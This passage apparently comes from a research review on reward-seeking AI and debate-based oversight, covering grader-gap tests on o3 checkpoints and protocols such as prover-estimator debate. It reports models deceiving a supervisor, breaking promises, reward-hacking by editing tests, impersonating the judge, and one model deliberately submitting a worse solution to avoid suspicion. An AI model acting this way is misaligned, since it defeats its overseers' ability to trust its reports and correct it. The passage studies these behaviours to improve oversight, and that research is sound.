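In one response from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the judge only runs tests on the code, and decided to deceive the supervisor. The gap was also small early in training and large late in training on a second test, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

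The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents in favour of finishing the task did not make it less honest. It did become far more honest when it believed the judge rewarded honesty. The documents described situations much like the test, which may have made the beliefs easier to apply there than elsewhere.

### Could something else explain the growing gap?

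Later checkpoints might simply remember the documents better, and they did mention the implanted beliefs more often. On ten of the tests, the share of the longest chains of thought that mentioned these beliefs rose from roughly 1% to 11%. Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gaps using only responses in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference. The three gaps involving the judge still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on those ten tests, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so this result is based on little data.

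Other explanations fit the results less well. The gap grew even among responses with reasoning of similar length, and it grew whether measured in percentages or log-odds. All four checkpoints answered direct questions about the judge's preferences almost perfectly. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for every party.

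In the four tests where the researchers counted mentions of preferences, however, the models' reasoning mentioned the judge's far more than anyone else's, and almost never those of users, leadership or EU law. A model that recalls only what the judge wants is not knowingly choosing the judge over the user. It might even take the judge's preference as a sign of what the user wants, which is the belief transfer that the opposing documents were meant to prevent. The broken promise is a clearer case of a knowing choice, because the model recalled both sides' preferences and followed the judge's.

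A model may simply associate judges with programming more closely than it does users or executives. Højmark and colleagues also mention, but have not run, a comparison that would test this by setting the judge's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely associated with programming.

### Checking the method on models of known disposition

Nobody knows o3's true disposition, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the judge, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For the version trained to please the judge, the judge's gap over users was 81 points.

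On three harder tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the judge. The researchers think this happened because the training had worked less well on this version and the original model already leaned towards the judge. This version had still moved towards users compared with the original. Changes between two versions of a model are therefore easier to trust than the sign of a single gap, especially as any difference in how persuasive the documents are affects both versions alike.

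A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to reward-hack by editing the tests instead of solving the problem. This specific trick need not involve any thought about a judge, and the documents never mentioned it. The grader gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three other parties, still rose in both models.

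| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply, which agrees with its larger change. For Kimi K2.5, the result did not carry over to the broken-promise test, where the gaps were small or negative and very uncertain. In that test, one of the three style features almost never appeared in the model's output, whatever the documents said about it.

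### Signals inside the model

Anthropic has looked for awareness of the judge in its models' internal activity and reports the findings in system cards, the documents released with new models that describe their tests. Højmark and colleagues summarise several from 2026. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote guesses about what a judge would probably check and shaped their output to match. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

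Anthropic trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Claude Fable 5. The probes showed that the model distinguishes training tasks that are easy to exploit for reward from those that are not, and that the distinction grew during training. Anthropic then directly weakened the model's internal representation of the judge. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which shows that the representation was influencing what the model did.

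This is a different kind of causal evidence, and it doesn't require false documents, but its implications are fairly mild. According to the system card, weakening the representation mostly reduced habits of style and presentation that judges encourage, and did not make the model markedly more misaligned. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in training. Højmark and colleagues point out that these findings concern awareness and do not measure reward-seeking itself. A model can detect that its work will be scored and still do what the user asked.

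The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes behaviour that is harder to read as mere awareness. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Ordinary reading or reward-seeking?

Critics of the concept of metagaming object that a model has to infer from the text whether the prompt's writer meant the scoring of a task to be inside or outside "the scenario". People who face an ambiguous exam question also wonder who wrote it and what answer that person would accept. One of the examples that Schoen and Nitishinskaya link to is a test question about whether a piece of text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it is hard to see how a model could answer it without thinking about its developers.

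The researchers concede that the concept is loose and could be improved, but reply that many cases are clearer, such as when a model decides not to cheat because a monitor might notice, even though the task mentions no monitor. Their original post had already described metagaming as harmless in itself and broadly useful, and reported that o3's reasoning did not resemble that of generally malicious models. A high rate of metagaming is therefore a reason to test a model further, but it provides little evidence about the model's aims.

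The two-copy method answers part of the objection. Careful reading of a user's request should lead a model to what the user wants, so it gives the model no reason to follow the judge's preferences when they differ from the user's. The critics' account fits the promise-breaking test poorly, because the late checkpoint recalled its developer's wishes and acted against them. It fits the coding style results better, because there the model may never have considered the user.

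A second objection, drawn from everyday experience, is that models that exploit scored tasks usually do ordinary work without trying to cheat. Their most irritating habits, such as stock phrases, also persist after a user has explained that they don't help. These habits look like fixed reflexes from training, which would have a grader gap of zero. Højmark and colleagues can accept most of this, because they define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Their results come mainly from short coding problems, and they do not claim that o3 would behave the same way in conversation.

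People also disagree about why models follow the judge. In the discussion after *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argues that a model with hidden long-term aims would be foolish to reveal itself by taking such an obvious reward, so a model that does so probably cares only about the reward at hand. The reply is that capability training had never penalised such behaviour, and that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the user secretly wanted it. The grader gap cannot settle this, because a model with either motive would follow the judge.

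### A test plan

A designer who wants to know whether training on verdicts has produced a policy that follows its judge could proceed as follows.

1. Save checkpoints before, during and after the training, and choose test tasks that resemble the policy's intended work. A result on coding tasks may not hold for medical advice.
2. Have a monitor read the chains of thought, and have people read a sample as well to catch unfamiliar vocabulary. Record what the policy did next to what it wrote. Keep the monitor's findings out of the reward, or the policy may learn to write less.
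3. Put a conflicting reward in the prompt as a cheap first screen, with the preferences swapped in half the prompts, and vary the wording and position. Treat a consistent shift as a warning and ignore small differences between checkpoints.
4. Train pairs of copies with opposite beliefs. The smallest useful version needs four copies of each checkpoint: two that set the judge against users, and two that set users against a party other than the judge, to reveal any general change in how the policy responds to authority.
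5. Ask the copies directly what each party prefers, then count how often either preference appears in their reasoning during the tasks. If only the judge's preference appears, the gap does not show that the policy would knowingly go against the user.
6. Include a version of the policy trained to please the judge. If the method finds no gap there, a gap of zero in the real policy means nothing.

With 300 responses from each copy, the 95% margin of error is up to 8 points either way for a gap, and up to 11 for the difference between two checkpoints' gaps. A change like the one from 16 to 78 points is far outside that range, but confirming a change of 10 points would take more responses and repeated fine-tuning.

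The published experiments cover coding style and honesty about actions. A designer worried about evaluation simulators, which report what the judge would believe, would have to adapt the method to factual questions. One copy's documents would describe a judge who accepts only "Philadelphia" as the capital of Pennsylvania, and the other's a judge who accepts only "Harrisburg". Both sets would describe users who want the true answer. These documents might also change what the copies believe about Pennsylvania, so the designer would have to ask each copy the same question in a setting where it expects no judge, and count only the copies that still answer "Harrisburg".

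## Rules for judging a debate between AI systems

A policy that predicts its judge instead of the truth does less harm if the judge is hard to mislead. Debate is meant to make the judge harder to mislead by giving a second AI system a reason to point out what the judge would otherwise miss. Each debater earns reward only for winning, so neither has a direct reason to tell the truth. To win, each has to predict the opponent's replies and what the judge will believe after hearing both sides.

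In the programming example, a judge who has read only the project plan rewards a single policy for repeating the plan's estimate of 20 hours. In a debate, an opponent that has also read the code can answer 25 and show the judge the part of the code that the plan overlooked. The judge will choose 25 if they can follow this evidence, but otherwise will still choose 20, however much the opponent knows.

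### The original argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who expects a competent opponent does best by being honest. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

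In the paper's example, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice, who goes first, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, since the judge follows one line of argument instead of weighing every consideration. For the same reason, exposing a single flaw is enough to win even if the opponent's other points were good, which human judges may find unnatural. In a small experiment with images of digits, making debaters commit to an answer in advance raised the judge's accuracy from 74% to 89%.

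A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work out alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of these figures must be wrong. Bob points to it, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who checks one system's answers can settle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games.

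Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In a procedure called cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, which total log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation with s steps, or 23 bits for about a million steps. Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

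Both results also assume that the judge decides the last, simplest point correctly. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and Bob may have to rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and they don't know whether people reach it. They suggest training judges, giving better ones more weight, or taking a majority vote, although a vote would not help when most judges share a misconception.

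The debaters must also be about equally strong, or one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Using the same model for both sides solves this problem. A subtler risk is that two debaters that have learned to be honest get no practice at exposing lies, so one of them can later return to lying and win for a while.

### A judge who hears only part of the evidence

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) examines what happens when a debate ends before the judge has heard everything relevant. In its model, a list of features describes the world, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The debaters know all the features. They state their answers, and then each debater truthfully reveals one feature in each of N rounds. The judge starts with correct prior probabilities and updates them on what the debaters reveal.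 The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Suppose the question is whether all five modules of a program work. They do, but the judge initially gives each module an independent 50% chance of working. In a debate of two rounds, the honest debater can show that two modules work, while the opponent reveals two irrelevant facts, such as file sizes. The judge still gives each of the other three modules a 50% chance, so believes the program works with probability 1/2³ = 12.5%. An answer of 12.5% therefore beats the true answer, 100%. With five rounds, the honest debater could have shown that all five modules work and won.

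In general, the true answer wins if the question depends on no more features than there are rounds, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. With even one more feature than rounds, the error can be as large as possible. A dishonest debater can also use up rounds by raising unlikely problems that the honest one has to explain away.

The result depends on Kovařík and Carey's assumption that the judge is naive and ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what to reveal. If the opponent revealed only irrelevant facts, a more careful judge would conclude that no module was broken, because revealing a broken one would have won the debate. This judge needs only one round to reach the truth if the opponent knows the state of every module and wants to win. Cross-examination relies on the same inference, since the judge accepts every step that Bob doesn't dispute.

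On some questions, a judge can't favor either answer until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of the five modules work, a judge who gives each module a 50% chance of working stays at 50% until the state of all five is known. A judge who starts out almost sure that every module is broken does worse, because each time a debater shows that one works, the judge swings from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, so whoever speaks last can win.

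A designer can look for this problem by running the same debate with the speaking order reversed. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the worst-case error is at least half the difference between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders. A large difference therefore means a large worst-case error, but a small difference doesn't rule one out. For example, in the two-round debate about whether all five modules work, both orders lead to the same wrong belief of 12.5%.

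Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other. The order of the facts then doesn't matter, and each debater presents its strongest ones. But the judge still counts only the facts presented. If 32 facts support one answer and 8 equally strong facts support the other, the judge in a four-round debate sees four of each. These cancel out, so the debate doesn't change the judge's view.

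### Announcing an irrelevant criterion

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows that a judge can do much better in this situation by announcing a suitable rule in advance. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists with opposing biases. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. The politician has time to check eight examples, four from each economist. Both economists can easily supply four, so the politician can't tell from this which side has more support.

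Suppose the politician announces a preference for examples from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify, so the criterion still indicates how many examples each side had to choose from.

In a cleaner version, the politician publishes a random ranking of all the examples that either economist might present, and the economist who presents the higher-ranked example wins. So each economist does best by presenting their highest-ranked example. Each of the 40 available examples is equally likely to rank highest, and the wrong side has 8 of them, so it wins with probability 8/40 = 20%.

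The politician can reduce this error by asking for bundles of examples and ranking every possible bundle. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 bundles of four, while one with 8 examples can form only 70. The wrong side now wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

| Examples in each bundle | Bundles available to the right side | Bundles available to the wrong side | Wrong side wins |
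|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

Under this rule, each side does best by presenting the highest-ranked bundle available, whatever the other side presents. Neither side has to guess what the judge finds persuasive or what the opponent will do, so higher-order beliefs no longer affect the outcome.

A complete list would cover almost 65 million possible bundles for each economist, because the politician considers 200 historical periods. A published formula that turns any bundle into a random-looking number could replace the list, and an AI debater could easily search 35,960 bundles for the one with the highest number. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how well debaters would respond to compressed rules in general.

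### How small the error can be

If the right side has m options and the wrong side has n, a random ranking has an error of n/(m + n). When debaters don't know each other's evidence, no other rule can do much better in general. Heckett and Conitzer construct a case in which every rule has an error of at least n/(2m).

When the debaters do know each other's evidence, a different rule does better. The politician marks about 0.45% of the bundles at random and announces that a marked bundle beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked bundles, a coin toss decides in advance which wins. On average, the right side then has about 162 marked bundles and the wrong side has 0.3. In about 73% of cases the wrong side has none and loses. If it has one, each of the right side's marked bundles has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. The right side can find that bundle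 because it knows what the opponent could present. The error is at most 0.0035%, and as the ratio m/n grows, the bound for this type of rule shrinks faster than any inverse power of the ratio.

Finding a perfect rule is much harder than finding a good one. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a rule with zero error exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Calculating the error of a given rule takes only polynomial time, so a designer can draw rules at random and keep the one with the lowest error. But that time grows with the size of a full description of every possible situation and option, which may be enormous.

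### What an announced rule requires

The judge must be able to check the evidence. The politician verifies all eight examples, and an economist who submits a false one loses immediately. If debaters could invent examples without getting caught, both sides could produce the top-ranked bundle, and the ranking would not distinguish between them.

The judge also has to stick to the rule. After seeing the examples, the politician may find the lower-ranked bundle more convincing and want to choose that side. If the economists expect this, they will pick the most persuasive examples, and the advantage of having more to choose from shrinks. A program can apply an arbitrary ranking consistently, but a human rater or a language model might not. In debates with several turns, some rules can't be enforced because the judge never sees how a debater would have replied to a statement the opponent didn't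 make.

Most importantly, the rule works reliably only if the true side has more evidence. Bundles amplify any majority, right or wrong, so if a popular misconception has 32 supporting documents and the truth has 8, the rule with bundles of four picks the misconception 99.8% of the time. Bundles also do little when the numbers are close. With 21 examples against 19, the side with fewer still wins 39% of the time. Because the result depends on these numbers, the judge has to decide beforehand what counts as a separate piece of evidence, or thirty articles that repeat one report will count as thirty pieces.

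### Errors that neither debater can find

The original argument for debate assumes that a debater can find the error in an opponent's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where this fails. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. Such arguments had appeared in earlier debate experiments.

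Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly find out that the claim is false by running a standard test, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these four sub-claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. He guesses a range, Alice divides it into four again, and so on. After ten rounds, the chance that Bob has guessed correctly every time is less than one in a million. If he has guessed wrong even once, the remaining range contains no factor, so Alice's claim about it is true and she wins.

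Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task from finding the false sub-claim to estimating probabilities. Their protocol calls Alice the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice answers the main question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a reward that is larger on average the more probability Bob assigns to Alice's answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or makes no bet, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
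3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice has just split. Alice wins or loses in proportion to the gap between the new probability and the old one, depending on the direction of the bet.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it with higher stakes.
5. When a sub-claim is simple enough, the human judge decides it, which settles the last bet.

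In the primes example, Bob first gives a probability near zero that x is prime, so Alice gains almost nothing from the first step. Bob then estimates that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor, with a 25% chance for each. This implies that x is not prime, which agrees with his first estimate, so Alice can't win a bet on the difference. Alice next picks a range, which Bob thinks has a 75% chance of containing no factor. If Alice bets that this is too low, and the judge could check the range at once, she would win 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero. Bob never has to find the factor, and Alice can profit only by knowing something that Bob's probabilities leave out.

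### What the prover–estimator theorem guarantees

The guarantee for honest provers requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the sub-claims. If the probability of error in each sub-claim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument with 99 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 99, because a single error is enough to overturn it.

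If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a stable argument with d levels, she can get an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. Under the same theorem, for any strategy Alice uses, including a dishonest one, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more, and the limit holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

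An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the paper as authors after that version found and fixed the error. The revised paper appeared in July 2026.

The protocol rejects true answers when the only available arguments for them are unstable, as with mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest. The computation Bob needs also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and more than a billion for ten.

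The limit on dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer on some of them. It also holds only if Bob's strategy is adapted to Alice's, which makes training harder than if one strategy worked against every opponent.

### A simpler protocol from 2026

The three researchers who corrected the theorem have since worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen to remove several of these limitations. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and states which are true. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, Bob demonstrates this and Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from how the sub-claims combine, and the debate continues with that sub-claim until the judge can decide.

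Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when no majority does. She must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of them. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the outcome, and Bob might have only a 2% chance of picking it. Under a rule that limits ρ to 4, Alice loses for relying on such a narrow majority, even if her count is right.

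With d levels, a false answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each side's honest strategy is best whatever the other does. Bob needs to know how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but not which of them are false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn the judge's opinions only by asking can use substantially fewer questions, so further progress requires another assumption about human judgment.

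All of this assumes that the judge decides the final claim correctly. If the judge made independent errors on 1% of final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. A designer could then not treat a single loss as proof of a false answer. The designer would have to distinguish a loss rate of 1% from one of about 2.5%, which takes many more debates. If the judge makes the same mistake about a final claim every time, repeating the debate cannot correct it.

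## What debate experiments have found

The simplest way for a debater to appeal to a judge is to argue for what the judge already believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this when they can choose their side. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 moral and opinion questions, repeating and rewording them, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. For each question, they then described a judge whose character suggested the opposite opinion to the model's, told the model to convince this judge, and let it pick a side. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

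All four models often dropped their earlier opinion and tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they had an opponent. Since the prompt made winning the goal, choosing the judge's side was a sensible way to follow instructions. It doesn't show that these models would misstate their opinion to a user who simply asked for it.

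The experiment also doesn't show whether switching helped the debaters. They were addressing a judge with a persona, but the debates were decided by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no persona and was instructed to be objective. With this judge, every model was more persuasive when it argued for its earlier opinion than when it argued against it. The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Haiku also chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever debater argued for it, so its own opinion probably decided many of them. If the debaters shared that opinion, as models with similar training often do, a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too.

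The strongest debater was o3, which won 61% of its debates against Claude, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini when both sides spoke simultaneously. When they took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all pairings but one. GPT-5 also compared single arguments by the same model. It rated those against the model's earlier opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported, but that side was less persuasive in debates, so high ratings for individual arguments don't reliably predict who will win.

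Questions of opinion have no correct answers, so this experiment could not measure the judge's accuracy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did measure accuracy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They had GPT-4o judge the claims while playing people with various backgrounds and beliefs. The judge was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew its persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing the persona did not lower accuracy, but both debaters knew it and neither had been trained to use it. The simulated judges are also a rough substitute for people, since they agreed with the real participants' verdicts only about two thirds of the time.

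### Debaters with evidence the judge lacks

In most early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes the usual design, in which the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. They quote the story, and the judge can trust that the quotations are genuine. A judge who guesses is right half the time. Two experiments from 2022 found that short debates didn't help judges. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

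A 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan comes closest to testing what happens when debaters adapt to a judge. The researchers produced debaters of varying persuasiveness from several models, for example by having a judge model pick the most convincing of several arguments (best-of-N). Greater persuasiveness made debaters more successful. It also made judges more accurate, because it helped debaters most when they were defending the right answer. Selecting arguments with one judge model also raised the accuracy of other judge models. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy and reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues.

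In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates. They assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time and trained it on preferred and rejected arguments. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. An earlier attempt to train debaters had produced no significant gain.

Consultancy is a weak baseline in such experiments. Michael reports that a model judge believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. If the judge believes the consultant equally often whether the consultant is right or wrong, and the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

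Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and gave the AI debaters reference sources to cite. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer talked people out of a right one about half the time.

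The contrast was sharpest among people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose to 71.1% with debate and fell to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics improved under both, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them could be due to chance. Holding the mainstream view did not protect people from a one-sided argument, perhaps because someone can believe that masks work in general without knowing whether a specific claim about cloth masks is true.

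### Debaters and judges with the same material

Some of debate's early success came simply from giving the judge evidence. In Khan's experiment, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge who just answered the question.

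In their own experiments, the researchers used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no private documents. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, and did not tell the debaters what the judge believed. The table compares these people with several models that received no instructions about what to believe.

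| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. However, people had far more room to improve because the design made many of them start out wrong. With roughly 90 people in this condition, their final accuracy of 57.6% also isn't clearly distinguishable from chance. Under consultancy, people's accuracy changed little, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

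Combining judges helped people more than it helped models. When groups of people voted after a debate, with confident votes counting more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate added nothing to what people had already gained from reading it. Among copies of Claude, discussion made minority judges give in to the majority, somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The researchers had told each copy in these panels what to believe about the topic, so the copies that held to their views may have done so partly because of the prompt.

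*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps one model judge and misleads another, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was right. Debate was compared with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen. The score gave equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

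| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange and took less computation.

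Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations from the simpler one that better judges benefit more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal themselves describe the condition as a minimum level of judge ability in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post that adds mathematics. Before relying on debate, a designer can at least measure how often the critic is right where the judge is wrong, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

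### Rhetoric aimed at people's weaknesses

In the experiments with people so far, debaters wrote whatever arguments they liked. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) instead gave one side a rhetorical advantage in most debates. Two models argued about which suspect was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate without reading the story. The side with the advantage used one of four techniques: padding its case, using jargon, relying on logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge on an early piece of information. That side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

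The four techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None had a significant effect by itself, though all four estimates were in the same direction. Judges were therefore less accurate when only the wrong side used one. Nobody tested what happens when both sides use them, as two debaters trained against the same judge probably would. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six language models towards the side using the technique and moved none away from it. Their result therefore applies to manipulation already crudely selected for its effect, and training would select for that effect much more strongly.

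Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it (48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest), but only 30% of judges identified it. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These are correlations, so telling judges to look for physical evidence might not help.

People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This is only weak evidence that their preference is the opposite of Haiku's, which favored the second speaker, because the experiment used only four stories and the same side always opened in each. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

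### Training with a critic

A critic that at first helps a judge reach the right verdict might learn to mislead the judge over thousands of rounds of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

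When Alice trained without Bob, the critic, it learned to get the judge's approval. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of Alice's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell from its peak while the reward kept rising. When Alice trained with Bob, it did not develop these tricks, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

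| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the analysis treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent. Keeping accuracy from falling after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the decline has started and so can't stop training in time.

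Bob learned to suit the judge. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but later it almost never did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It found real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote increasingly long critiques and won nearly every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them. Their limits of 50 to 150 words restrained Bob but left it less room to explain subtle errors.

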